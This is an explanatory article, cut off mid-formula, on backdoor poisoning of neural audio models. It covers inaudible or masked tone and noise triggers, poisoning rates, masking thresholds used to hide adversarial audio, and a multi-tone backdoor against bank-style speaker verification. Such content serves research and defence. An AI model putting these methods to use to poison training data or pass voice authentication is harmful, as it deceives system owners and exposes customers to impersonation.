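# Frequency-shaped noise as a hidden backdoor trigger in neural audio models

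## Backdoors and how audio models take in sound

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a machine-learning model give a chosen output when its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be a sound in audio models that recognise speakers, act on spoken commands, transcribe speech or answer questions about recordings. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists tones, ultrasound, ambient sound and room echo among the triggers that researchers have tried. Shaped noise is an added signal whose energy lies within chosen frequency bands, and a single tone is its narrowest case.

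The standard example comes from images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took photographs of American road signs, added a square the size of a Post-it note to some of the stop signs, and changed their labels to "speed limit". A detector trained on these images read more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unmarked images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on untouched data, so testing it only on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the problem. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

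The procedure is the same for audio, and *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three stages. First, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training recordings and gives them a new label. Then somebody trains the model as usual, perhaps without knowing about the change. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to a new recording and gets the chosen output.

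Ordinary training is enough to plant the rule because training reduces the total error over whatever examples it receives. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, write the goal as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(f(x;\theta),y) + L(f(x';\theta),y')\,]$$

Here θ is the model's adjustable parameters, f(x;θ) is its output for a recording x, and L is the penalty for missing the label. The first term covers clean recordings with correct labels y, and the second covers recordings x′ that carry the trigger and the attacker's label y′. The procedure has no step that flags the second term as suspect. A model can make both terms small by doing its normal task and also detecting the trigger. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in their road-sign detector, where some neurons in the last convolutional layer became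 active only when the sticker was there.

### Measuring a backdoor

Suppose a company has 1,000 recordings of ten spoken commands, and an attacker adds a faint tone to 50 and relabels them as "stop". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger, is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Gu and colleagues instead left the originals in place and added altered copies, which here would give 50 out of 1,050, or 4.8%.

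The company tests the finished model on 200 fresh recordings, 20 for each command. Without the tone, the model gets 188 right, so its clean accuracy is 94%. If the same model without poisoning would have scored 95%, the backdoor has lowered accuracy by one point. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the chosen output. To measure it, the company adds the tone to the 180 test recordings of words other than "stop", and the model answers "stop" for 171 of them, or 95%. The 20 real "stop" recordings are left out because any working model should answer "stop" for them anyway. A careful experimenter also runs the triggered recordings through an untampered model to check whether the tone by itself causes the errors.

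Raising the poisoning rate strengthens the rule but lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In experiments with four models that classify emotion in speech, *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) reports that the attack success rate climbed with the poisoning ratio, while clean accuracy fell noticeably at the higher ratios. Gu and colleagues saw the same trade-off with handwritten digits, where 10% was already enough for the attack to succeed. Customers check clean accuracy, so an attacker has good reason to poison as little as will work. Changing the labels also leaves evidence. "Clean-label" attacks avoid this by keeping every label correct, but they typically need more poisoned examples.

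### Why a backdoor is not an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. In the notation of Wen and colleagues, the attacker searches for a disturbance σ, no larger than some limit ε, for which the model's output f(x + σ) differs from f(x). The attacker fits the sound to an existing model, whereas with a backdoor the attacker can choose the sound first and training then fits the model to it. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), an adversarial example requires control of the input at the time of use, while backdoor poisoning requires control of both training data and later inputs.

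The shape of an adversarial disturbance depends on the weaknesses of a particular model, while a backdoor trigger can be as simple as a steady tone. The distinction isn't strict, because some attackers do compute their triggers. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) finds that adversarial disturbances work well when the attacker has full access to the model but often fail when a loudspeaker plays them into a room. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to outlast any cure for adversarial examples, because neural networks are supposed to pick out properties of an input and treat them specially.

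### Who could tamper with training

Data suppliers are the most obvious candidates for planting a backdoor. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, which learned from 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. That is about 78 years of continuous sound, far more than any team could listen through. The developers filtered the data for machine-made, misaligned or wrong-language transcripts. Such a filter might catch a false transcript, but it would not detect a faint tone in a recording whose transcript is good.

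A training service has more power because it can alter the data, the code or the finished parameters. The publisher of a pretrained model that others download and adapt also has this power. Gu and colleagues tested the risk from pretrained models by retraining part of their American sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, so the backdoor had survived in a weakened form. Audio developers routinely reuse models in this way. The speech and text model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) takes its audio encoder from an earlier project, which started from Whisper's parameters. Nothing suggests tampering in this case, but a model adapted from another can inherit a backdoor from it.

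NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training. The real incidents it cites involve a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, and none concerns audio. Kamel and colleagues add that poisoning of audio models lacks standard benchmarks, so success rates from different papers can seldom be compared directly.

### From air pressure to a table of numbers

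Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure, and a digital recording is a list of measurements of that pressure. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* explains that each cycle of a wave needs at least two measurements, one for the rise and one for the fall, so a recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. For telephone speech, sampled 8,000 times per second, that limit is 4,000 hertz (cycles per second). Whisper converts all audio to 16,000 samples per second, so its limit is 8,000 hertz. Proper conversion software filters out higher frequencies, which would otherwise show up in the recording as false, lower ones.

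The software then cuts the recording into short overlapping frames. Whisper's frames last 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds. A window function fades each frame in and out so that the cut edges do not add frequencies of their own. For each frame a Fourier transform computes the spectrum, the strength of every frequency component. The lecture slides *Speech Signal Analysis* give the formula:

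$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-j 2\pi kn/N}$$

The discrete Fourier transform multiplies the samples x[n] by a test wave of frequency number k and adds up the products. The sum is large if the frame contains that frequency and close to zero if it does not. With 400 samples, the test frequencies are 40 hertz apart. A steady tone produces a peak at the same frequency in every frame, while the peaks of speech keep moving.

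Most speech models do not use the spectrum at this resolution. They group it into mel bands, which follow the way people judge pitch: narrow at low frequencies, wide at high ones. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter converts a frequency f in hertz to mels with

$$m = 1127 \ln\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

By this formula, 8,000 hertz is 2,840 mels, and the halfway point, 1,420 mels, is near 1,770 hertz. If 80 bands divide this range evenly in mels, the lower half of them cover less than a quarter of the range in hertz. Neighbouring bands are then about 28 hertz apart around 200 hertz and about 240 hertz apart around 7,000 hertz. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) describes the bands, in its step-by-step account of Whisper's procedure, as overlapping triangular filters. Each filter adds up the energy in its part of the spectrum, giving the most weight to the centre. The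 last step takes the logarithm of each sum, which compresses the range between loud and faint sounds.

The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a table with one row per band and one column per frame. For Whisper, 30 seconds of audio become 80 rows and 3,000 columns. Newer models have changed these settings little. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the same 16,000 samples per second and the same frames, but with 128 bands instead of 80. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni also uses those settings.

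The table goes to the encoder, the part of the model that turns sound into the internal representation that later parts use. Whisper's encoder first halves the number of columns, so that each remaining position stands for 20 milliseconds, and then passes them through a stack of layers that combine information across the whole segment. In Qwen3.5-Omni, each position covers about 160 milliseconds. A very short trigger therefore shares its position with the surrounding speech, though it is not necessarily lost. Some models, such as wav2vec 2.0, skip the table and learn from the raw samples. They are still limited to frequencies below half the sampling rate, but don't depend on the mel bands.

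### Decibels and signal-to-noise ratio

Decibels measure the ratio between two sound powers on a logarithmic scale. The value is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 10 decibels mean ten times the power, 20 mean a hundred times, and 3 mean roughly double. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, the height of the wave, so a difference of 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude. The loudness of a sound in a room, such as 60 decibels, is relative to a fixed reference near the faintest audible level. An audio file alone has no such absolute level because its loudness depends on the playback volume.

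The signal-to-noise ratio is the level of the speech minus the level of the added noise, both in decibels. Speech at 60 decibels with noise at 40 gives a ratio of 20 decibels. At a ratio of 0 decibels the two are equally strong, and below 0 the noise is stronger.

The overall signal-to-noise ratio can be misleading when the noise is shaped. For example, if the speech has a total power of 1,000 units and the noise has 10, the ratio is 20 decibels. If all of the noise is in a narrow band where the speech has only 1 unit, the power in that band rises from 1 unit to 11, an increase of more than 10 decibels in the log-mel spectrogram. The same noise in a band where the speech has 500 units would raise the power there by less than a tenth of a decibel.

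### How an added sound escapes notice

A sound can escape notice because its frequency is too high for people to hear, as with the ultrasonic triggers of Koffas and colleagues that Huang and colleagues cite, or because it is too faint to hear at its frequency. Young, healthy ears hear up to about 20,000 hertz. Proper conversion to 16,000 samples per second removes any tone above that limit, so an ultrasonic trigger needs a model with a much higher sampling rate. A faint trigger does not have this restriction, but listeners may hear it if they turn up the volume.

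Other sounds can also mask the trigger. A sound must be louder to be heard when another sound is close to it in frequency or time, so speech can hide a noise that would be clearly audible in silence.

A trigger can also be audible but unremarkable. Huang and colleagues list attacks that use music and natural sounds, which a listener may take for part of the scene. Simple tones are less effective as hidden triggers because people can often hear them, according to Wang and colleagues. Software may detect a trigger that a listener misses, since programs that rate speech quality can tell recordings with added noise from clean ones, as Huang and colleagues note. An everyday sound may also occur in recordings that nobody has tampered with and set off the backdoor when the attacker didn't intend it.

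## How noise is shaped, and why a model registers what a listener misses

Shaped noise usually begins as white noise, a series of random numbers with the same average power at every frequency. At 16,000 samples per second, it covers 0 to 8,000 hertz and sounds like a steady hiss. A band filter keeps the part between two chosen frequencies and weakens the rest. The simplest method is to compute the noise's Fourier transform, set the values outside the band to zero and convert the result back into sound. Many filters instead replace each sample with a weighted sum of the samples around it. The weights form a short wave, so parts of the noise with a similar frequency add up while the others mostly cancel. These filters cut off gradually, so a little noise remains just outside the band.

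The next step is to set the level of the filtered noise. To reach a target signal-to-noise ratio of S decibels, the experimenter multiplies the filtered noise b by a factor g and adds it to the speech x. The factor depends on the power P of each:

$$x' = x + g\,b, \qquad g = \sqrt{\frac{P_x}{P_b \cdot 10^{S/10}}}$$

If the speech has a power of 1,000 units, the filtered noise has a power of 40, and the target signal-to-noise ratio is 20 decibels, then g is 0.5. Halving the noise's amplitude cuts its power to 10 units, a hundredth of the speech's power.

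Narrowing the band at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio concentrates the noise. Filtering white noise that extends to 8,000 hertz down to a band 1,000 hertz wide leaves an eighth of its power, so the remaining noise has to be eight times as powerful, or 9 decibels higher, to reach the same ratio. A single tone is the extreme case, with all of its power at one frequency.

The signal-to-noise ratio also depends on how the experimenter measures the speech. If half of a recording is silence, averaging the speech power over the whole file instead of only the spoken parts halves it, which lowers the ratio by 3 decibels for the same noise. Some descriptions use the loudest moments of the speech instead of the average, which gives a higher ratio.

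### Why training picks up the noise

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 recordings of ten spoken commands carry a tone and the false label "stop". If those 50 come from the other nine commands and from different speakers, they share only the tone and the new label. A model that relies on the words alone gets all 50 wrong according to their labels. It could reduce that error by memorising each recording separately, but a single rule, that the tone means "stop", covers all 50. The rule has no exceptions in the training data because no other recording contains the tone.

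The arithmetic of training favours this rule from the beginning. Most classifiers end with a layer that multiplies internal features by weights and converts the sums into probabilities. With the usual penalty for errors, recording i changes the weight between feature j and the answer "stop" in proportion to

$$(y_i - p_i)\,h_{ij}$$

Here y is 1 if the label is "stop" and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the model currently gives to "stop", and h is the strength of the feature in that recording. Before training, p is about 0.1 because the model gives each of the ten answers roughly the same probability. Suppose a feature has strength 1 when the tone is present and 0 when it is absent. Each of the 50 altered recordings contributes 0.9, for a total of 45, and the other recordings contribute nothing. Now suppose another feature detects the word "left". If the attacker relabelled six recordings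 of "left", they contribute 5.4, but the 94 untouched ones contribute −9.4. The total is −4, so training weakens the link between "left" and "stop" while it strengthens the link between the tone and "stop".

This calculation assumes that the model already has a feature for the tone. In a deep network the earlier layers have to develop one, which is harder if the tone barely changes the input. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their road-sign detector that respond to stickers, which suggests that networks can develop such a feature for a visible mark. If all 50 recordings came from one microphone, the model might partly learn the sound of the microphone, and the tone would work less well in recordings from other microphones. A large network might also memorise the 50 recordings, so that it fits the training data perfectly but does not respond to the tone in new recordings.

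An attacker can add the same stretch of noise every time or generate new noise for each recording. If the noise is new, its individual samples change from one recording to the next, but its average power in the band stays the same. Models that use a spectrogram are well suited to picking up this regularity. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked a recogniser that keeps the magnitude of each frequency component and discards its phase, the position of the wave within its cycle.

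The power of random noise still varies from frame to frame. The typical variation, as a fraction of the average, is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{B\,T}}$$

for a bandwidth of B hertz and a frame of T seconds. For noise 1,000 hertz wide in a 25-millisecond frame, this is a fifth, or a little under 1 decibel. For noise only 40 hertz wide, the variation is as large as the average itself. A steady tone does not vary in this way, so a narrower band of noise is not always a more regular pattern.

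### The quietest audible sound

The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a person can hear a tone with no other sound present. Because the chance of hearing a tone rises gradually with its level, Moore, in the handbook chapter *Psychoacoustics*, defines the threshold by a chosen probability, such as 75% correct answers when a listener picks between two alternatives and guessing would give 50%.

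The standard approximation for this threshold carries Terhardt's name. Beauchamp (2014), in *Terhardt article*, a message to a mailing list on hearing, quotes it from a textbook by Bosi and Goldberg, who credit Terhardt's *Calculating virtual pitch* (1979):

$$T(f) = 3.64 f^{-0.8} - 6.5\,e^{-0.6(f-3.3)^2} + 10^{-3} f^4$$

The frequency f is in kilohertz (thousands of hertz), and the result is in decibels. The first term raises the threshold at low frequencies, so a tone at 100 hertz needs about 23 decibels to be heard. The second term lowers the threshold around 3,300 hertz, where hearing is most sensitive. Moore attributes this sensitivity mainly to a resonance of the outer ear and ear canal, which strengthens sounds near 3,000 hertz by about 15 decibels. The third term is negligible for most speech sounds but grows very quickly above 10,000 hertz.

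The formula describes an average listener. According to Moore, a person's threshold at a given frequency can be 20 decibels above or below the average and still count as normal, so a tone that most people miss may be obvious to someone with sensitive ears. Age raises the threshold most at high frequencies. The threshold is also higher for short tones, rising by about 3 decibels with each halving of duration below about 200 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond tone must be about 6 decibels stronger than a 200-millisecond tone to be heard.

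### Critical bands and masking

The ear separates a complex sound into overlapping frequency ranges. Each place along the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue in the inner ear, responds to a limited range of frequencies. A critical band is the range within which sounds interfere strongly with one another.

Researchers measure these auditory filters by playing a tone in the middle of a gap in a band of noise. As they widen the gap, less noise gets through the filter around the tone, and listeners can hear the tone at a lower level. The speed of that improvement reveals the shape of the filter. For young listeners with normal hearing, Moore gives the equivalent width in hertz as

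$$\text{ERB} = 24.7\,(0.00437F + 1)$$

where F is the centre frequency in hertz. The abbreviation stands for equivalent rectangular bandwidth, the width of a box-shaped filter with the same peak that would let through the same total power of white noise.

The following table compares the auditory filters with the 80 mel bands described earlier. The thresholds come from Terhardt's formula.

| Frequency | Threshold in quiet | Width of auditory filter | Spacing of mel bands |
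|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hertz | 13 dB | 46 hertz | 28 hertz |
| 1,000 hertz | 3 dB | 133 hertz | 53 hertz |
| 4,000 hertz | −3 dB | 456 hertz | 146 hertz |
| 7,000 hertz | 3 dB | 780 hertz | 240 hertz |

At high frequencies, the model's mel bands are much narrower than the ear's filters, so they mix a tone with less of the surrounding speech. At 7,000 hertz, the ear's filter is about three times as wide as the mel band. If the speech is spread evenly across the filter's range, the tone stands out about 5 decibels more in the mel band than in the ear's filter. The model's advantage is smaller at 200 hertz, partly because a 25-millisecond frame cannot separate frequencies much closer than 40 hertz.

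In the simplest account of masking, a listener hears a tone if it is strong enough compared with the other sound passing through the same auditory filter. Loud speech at 1,000 hertz can therefore hide a faint tone at 1,050 hertz but has little effect on one at 4,000 hertz.

A sound masks frequencies above its own better than those below, especially when it is loud. Moore describes an experiment in which a narrow band of noise around 410 hertz masked tones of various frequencies. When the experimenters raised the noise by 10 decibels, the threshold for hearing tones near 410 hertz rose by about 10 decibels, while the threshold for tones between about 1,300 and 2,000 hertz rose by more than 10.

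Masking also extends in time. A loud sound can hide fainter sounds for roughly 100 milliseconds after it stops and about 20 milliseconds before it starts, so hearing has time to recover during a half-second pause between words. Two steady tones close together in frequency produce beats, a regular rise and fall in loudness, which can reveal a tone that would otherwise be inaudible. Random noise doesn't produce regular beats, so it can be less noticeable than an added tone of the same power.

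### Computed masking thresholds in adversarial examples

In research on adversarial examples, Schönherr and colleagues decided where to place noise using the masking model that MP3 compression uses to discard the parts of a recording people are unlikely to hear. The model limited how much they could change the sound at each moment and frequency. Within those limits, they searched for changes that would make Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser, transcribe a sentence of their choice.

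The limits made the attack harder. Without them, the recogniser's transcripts had a word error rate of only 1.43% when compared with the chosen sentences. The error rate rose to 64.29% when the noise could exceed the hearing thresholds by at most 20 decibels. Aligning the hidden sentence better in time with the original speech lowered it to 36.43%. The computed audibility of the noise fell from 11.62 to 5.49 decibels on the researchers' scale. The researchers reported success in up to 98% of cases with other settings and more computation.

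Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked the recogniser Lingvo and published the steps of their masking calculation. They first pick out the maskers, the strongest peaks in the spectrum of each short segment. A peak counts if it is above the threshold in quiet and is the highest within half a Bark on either side. The Bark scale divides the main hearing range into 24 critical bands, and one Bark is the width of one band. They then calculate how much each peak masks its neighbours:

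$$T = p - 6.025 - 0.275\,b + s$$

Here p is the level of the masker in decibels and b is its position on the Bark scale. The term s is zero at the masker's frequency and falls by 27 decibels for every Bark below it. Above the masker, s falls at the same rate unless the masker is louder than 40 decibels, in which case it falls by only 27 − 0.37(p − 40) decibels per Bark. Finally, Qin and colleagues add the powers corresponding to the individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet.

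They found it difficult to satisfy the masking limit from the outset, so their procedure first finds a small disturbance that fools the recogniser and then reshapes it to fit under the computed threshold. All 1,000 of their examples produced the intended transcript when fed directly to Lingvo, but none worked in simulated rooms with echoes. A version designed for such rooms succeeded about half the time, but listeners heard noise in 83% of those clips, compared with 6% of the clean ones.

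In *Imperio* (2019), attacks on Kaldi worked through real loudspeakers, whether or not they used hearing thresholds. The paper suggests a defence that limits recognition to the perceptible parts of the sound. *Disappeared Command* (2022) still used the same kind of masking constraint.

Schönherr and colleagues point out that an attack on an existing recogniser has to use the frequencies the recogniser was trained on. A backdoor trigger can use any band that reaches the model, so its placement can be less precise. However, noise that closely follows the masking threshold changes with every word, so it varies more than a steady tone. Hiding the trigger better may therefore make it harder for the model to learn.

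### A faint tone in speech and in a pause

Suppose speech reaches a listener with peaks of 65 decibels, accompanied by a steady tone 45 decibels lower, at 20 decibels. Terhardt's formula gives the threshold in quiet, the lowest level a listener can hear without other sound, as about 3 decibels at 1,000 hertz, −3 at 4,000 hertz and 66 at 16,000 hertz. Of tones at these three frequencies, only the one at 16,000 hertz would be too quiet to hear even without the speech, and a model that takes 16,000 samples per second cannot receive it.

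By the same formula, a 20-decibel tone is below the hearing threshold only under about 120 hertz or above about 11,800 hertz. A low hum is therefore the only tone at this level that is too quiet for an average listener to hear but that this model still registers. Recordings often already contain rumble at these low frequencies, which would make the hum less distinctive.

A listener will miss a tone elsewhere in the model's range only because of masking or poor listening conditions. If one of the 65-decibel peaks is at 1,000 hertz, the formula of Qin and colleagues gives a masked threshold of about 57 decibels at that frequency. The threshold falls to 20 decibels at roughly 800 and 1,370 hertz. The peak would hide the tone between these two frequencies, but not at 4,000 hertz, where only other parts of the speech could hide it.

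The effect on the model depends on the other sound in the tone's mel band. If speech fills the band at 50 decibels, it has a thousand times the power of the tone, and adding the tone raises the total by

$$10 \log_{10}(1 + 10^{-3}) \approx 0.004 \text{ decibels}$$

This figure is an average. In a single frame, the tone can reinforce or partly cancel a speech component, moving the value by up to about 0.3 decibels either way. The tone changes the model's input most where masking is weakest. If the speech in the band falls to 30 decibels, the tone adds about 0.4 decibels. In a pause with background noise at 10 decibels, the tone has ten times the power of the noise and adds about 10.4 decibels.

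A listener also has the best chance of hearing the tone in a pause, when no speech masks it. At 1,000 hertz the tone is about 17 decibels above the threshold in quiet, so an attentive person with headphones in a silent room might well notice it. An everyday listener can still miss it. Turning the volume down by 20 decibels puts the tone at 0 decibels, below the average threshold, but doesn't change the file, so the model still receives an increase of 10.4 decibels. Noise in the listener's room can also mask the tone without affecting the file.

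Some systems use voice activity detection, which marks the parts of a recording that contain speech so that the system can drop the rest. This would remove most of the pauses where the tone stands out, but the gaps within words might remain, along with quiet consonants that have little energy at the tone's frequency.

### Adding up small changes over many frames

A model's encoder combines information across the frames of a recording, so changes too small to matter in any one frame could, in principle, add up. If the values in N frames vary independently, averaging them reduces the random variation by a factor of the square root of N but leaves a constant shift unchanged.

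Averaging over frames is of limited use when the speech is loud. Suppose the speech level in a band typically varies by 10 decibels from frame to frame. The model would need to average more than five million independent frames, or about 15 hours of sound at 100 frames per second, to reduce the remaining variation to the size of a 0.004-decibel shift. With the speech at 30 decibels, the shift is 0.4 decibels and the model would need about 580 frames, or six seconds. In practice it would need more, because neighbouring frames overlap and contain similar speech. A shift equal to the remaining variation would also leave many errors.

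More training examples do not remove this limit. Thousands of recordings containing the tone may slowly push the weights in one direction, but the finished model still has to recognise the tone in a single new recording.

A plain average is a poor way to detect a steady tone, however. The tone keeps the level in its band from falling below 20 decibels, even when the speaker pauses. A model can therefore detect it by giving more weight to quiet frames or by responding to the lowest level in the band. In the example, the tone raises the level during a pause by 10.4 decibels. If the background noise varies by 3 decibels, this is more than three times the normal variation, so a few frames could be enough. Networks can learn to weight frames differently, and training on the relabelled recordings encourages this.

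A model that learns from raw samples could in principle also use longer stretches of audio to separate a steady tone from noise. A 25-millisecond frame separates frequencies 40 hertz apart, while a full second separates frequencies 1 hertz apart. The longer stretch spreads random background noise over 40 times as many frequency steps but keeps the tone in one step, which would improve the ratio of tone to noise there by 16 decibels. A log-mel spectrogram does not allow this because it has merged neighbouring frequencies and lost the phase. Experiments have to establish how much of the information available in the raw samples a trained model uses.

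### What counts as evidence of inaudibility

A high signal-to-noise ratio is weak evidence that people won't hear the noise, because it ignores frequency and timing. When Schönherr and colleagues allowed their noise to exceed the hearing thresholds by up to 20 decibels, successful examples had an average ratio of 21.76 decibels. When they allowed no excess, the average fell to 19.38 decibels. Yet the computed audibility for speech, over all examples, was also lower with no excess, at 3.05 decibels against 5.49 after the same number of search steps. The stricter setting added more noise in total but put it where people were less likely to hear it.

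Computed quality scores account for hearing by predicting how people would rate a recording. *Towards predicting binaural audio quality in listeners with normal and impaired hearing* (2025) reports a correlation of at least 0.9 between its model's predictions and measured data, but calls for tests with other types of distortion before drawing firmer conclusions. Even a high correlation would not prove that a trigger is inaudible, because the model could predict the average ratings of clearly different recordings well and still miss a faint tone in a pause.

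Masking models estimate audibility more directly, but their results depend on the assumed playback level. Qin and colleagues set the strongest component of the speech to 96 decibels. In their formula, a masker at that level and 1,000 hertz hides sounds one Bark higher if they are at least about 15 decibels quieter than the masker. At 65 decibels, which is closer to the speech in the example above, the same masker hides those sounds only if they are at least 26 decibels quieter. The calculation can therefore overstate masking at normal listening volume. It also describes average hearing and leaves out individual differences.

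Listening tests provide the strongest evidence, but the result depends on what listeners are asked to do. Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people in a soundproofed room to transcribe original and altered clips. The error rates were 12.59% and 12.61%, respectively, and nobody understood the hidden sentences. The noise therefore did not interfere with the speech, but it may still have been audible, because people can transcribe speech well over a hiss. In a separate test, 27 people whose answers passed a reliability check compared the altered clips with the originals. They usually rated the originals higher, so they could often hear a difference.

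Qin and colleagues recruited listeners online, asked them to wear headphones, and gave them three tests. In the first, listeners heard one clip and reported any background noise. They reported noise in 19% of clean clips and 23% of altered ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second, they heard both versions and picked the more natural one. They chose the clean clip 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the third, they judged whether two clips were identical. They said yes for 76% of pairs that contained a clean and an altered version, and for 85% of pairs that contained two copies of the same clip. Listeners became slightly better at spotting altered clips during the second half of the session.

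The single-clip question is the closest to everyday use, since a person who receives a recording seldom has the original. Side-by-side tests are more relevant to someone checking a training set, who may have clean copies. For a steady tone, the clips should also include pauses, and the experimenter should report the playback level. A test needs nearly 800 choices to have a reasonable chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 55% from guessing, so a small test that finds no difference proves little. Listeners can also sometimes detect a sound that is below threshold. By the 75% criterion in Moore's chapter, the 66% that Qin and colleagues measured would count as below threshold, although their listeners did better than chance.

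## Quiet single-frequency tones in speaker verification

Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. Banks including HSBC and Chase use it for telephone customers, according to *MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in such systems with quiet single-frequency tones. *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits them with the first backdoor attack on this task. The attacker in the 2020 scenario can change the training recordings but does not control the training procedure, and knows nothing about the customers who will later use the system.

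### From a voice to a yes or no

During training, a neural network learns to turn each recording into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Training pulls the vectors of one person's recordings together and pushes those of different people apart. At enrolment, a new customer records a few sentences, and the system stores the average of their vectors, v. When somebody later claims to be that customer, the system accepts the new recording x if

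$$s(f(x), v) > T$$

Here f is the trained network, s measures similarity and T is the threshold. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Raising the threshold makes the system accept fewer impostors but reject more genuine customers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two errors are equally common. If the system accepts 50 of 1,000 impostors and rejects 50 of 1,000 genuine customers, its equal error rate is 5%. A backdoored system should keep this rate close to that of a system without a backdoor, just as a backdoored classifier should keep its clean accuracy.

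Zhai and colleagues calculate the rate in an unusual way. They choose the threshold that minimises the sum of the two error rates and report the average of the two at that threshold. If a slightly higher threshold gave the system above 2% false acceptances and 7% false rejections, they would report 4.5%. Their figures are therefore equal to or lower than the standard ones.

### Why one tone cannot pass for everyone

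In the earlier example with spoken commands, the attacker could relabel recordings as "stop" because "stop" was one of the model's answers. A verification network has no label for a customer who enrols after training. The simplest workaround is to add the same tone to some recordings of every training speaker, in the hope that the network will give the tone a vector close to everyone's.

Zhai and colleagues expected this to fail because training pushes different speakers apart. Either the tone would not become similar to most of them, or all the vectors would move together and the system would no longer distinguish people. A short calculation shows the conflict. Suppose the vectors of N speakers all have the same similarity ρ to one another. The direction closest to all of them is their average, and its similarity to each speaker is

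$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

If 500 speakers have a pairwise similarity ρ of 0.1, the highest similarity c that one tone can have to all of them at once is only 0.32, so a single tone could not pass a threshold of 0.7 for every speaker. With 25 speakers and a ρ of 0.6, c rises to 0.78, and a single tone could pass for all of them.

Guo and colleagues saw the same thing when they plotted the vectors of 15 speakers. After they added one tone to every speaker's recordings, the tone's vector lay close to speaker 9's and far from the others.

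Zhai and colleagues therefore grouped the speakers by similarity. They ran the training recordings through a network without a backdoor, averaged the vectors for each speaker, and clustered the averages with a standard method. They then assigned each group a tone at its own frequency. A new customer probably sounds like the speakers in one group, so that group's tone may pass as the customer. The attacker does not know which group this is and has to try every tone.

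### Twenty tones for twenty groups

The experiments used two speech datasets, TIMIT and VoxCeleb. TIMIT contains high-quality recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. VoxCeleb contains noisier speech from YouTube videos, and the researchers used 20 recordings from each of 500 speakers. They trained on 90% of the data and tested on the rest.

The attacks targeted two types of network, d-vector and x-vector, named after the vectors they produce. Both took log-mel spectrograms with 40 bands as input. If those bands are evenly spaced in mels up to 8,000 hertz, 20 tones can have two bands each, which gives the network a way to tell them apart.

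The experiment used 20 groups, a poisoning rate of 15%, and tones 45 decibels below the loudest short stretch of speech, which is about 1/180 of its amplitude. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks on untouched recordings and on recordings with one tone for all speakers.

| Dataset and network | Tones in training | Equal error rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, d-vector | None | 4.3% | 2.5% |
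| | One | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| | 20 | 5.3% | 63.5% |
| TIMIT, x-vector | None | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| | One | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| | 20 | 4.0% | 47.3% |
| VoxCeleb, d-vector | None | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| | One | 21.1% | 99.5% |
| | 20 | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| VoxCeleb, x-vector | None | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| | One | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| | 20 | 15.7% | 45.0% |

The single tone almost never worked in three of the four cases. It succeeded against the d-vector network on VoxCeleb, but that network also became much worse at telling people apart, with its equal error rate rising from 12.0% to 21.1%. The x-vector network on VoxCeleb degraded nearly as much, even though the tone almost never worked against it.

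With 20 tones, the attack's success rate ranged from 45.0% to 63.5%. Zhai and colleagues describe the equal error rate as on par with that of networks without a backdoor. This is fair for three of the cases, where the error rate rose by about one percentage point. For the x-vector network on VoxCeleb, it rose by 4.4 points, from 11.3% to 15.7%, and a customer who could compare it with a network without a backdoor would probably notice.

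The samples were also small. A tenth of TIMIT's speakers is 63 people, and the researchers enrolled each five times. If each person's five results tend to agree, chance could move a success rate of 63.5% by about 12 points in either direction.

### Counting any tone that passes

An attack in this table counts as a success if any of the 20 tones passes. If each tone had the same chance p of passing and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

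$$1 - (1-p)^{20}$$

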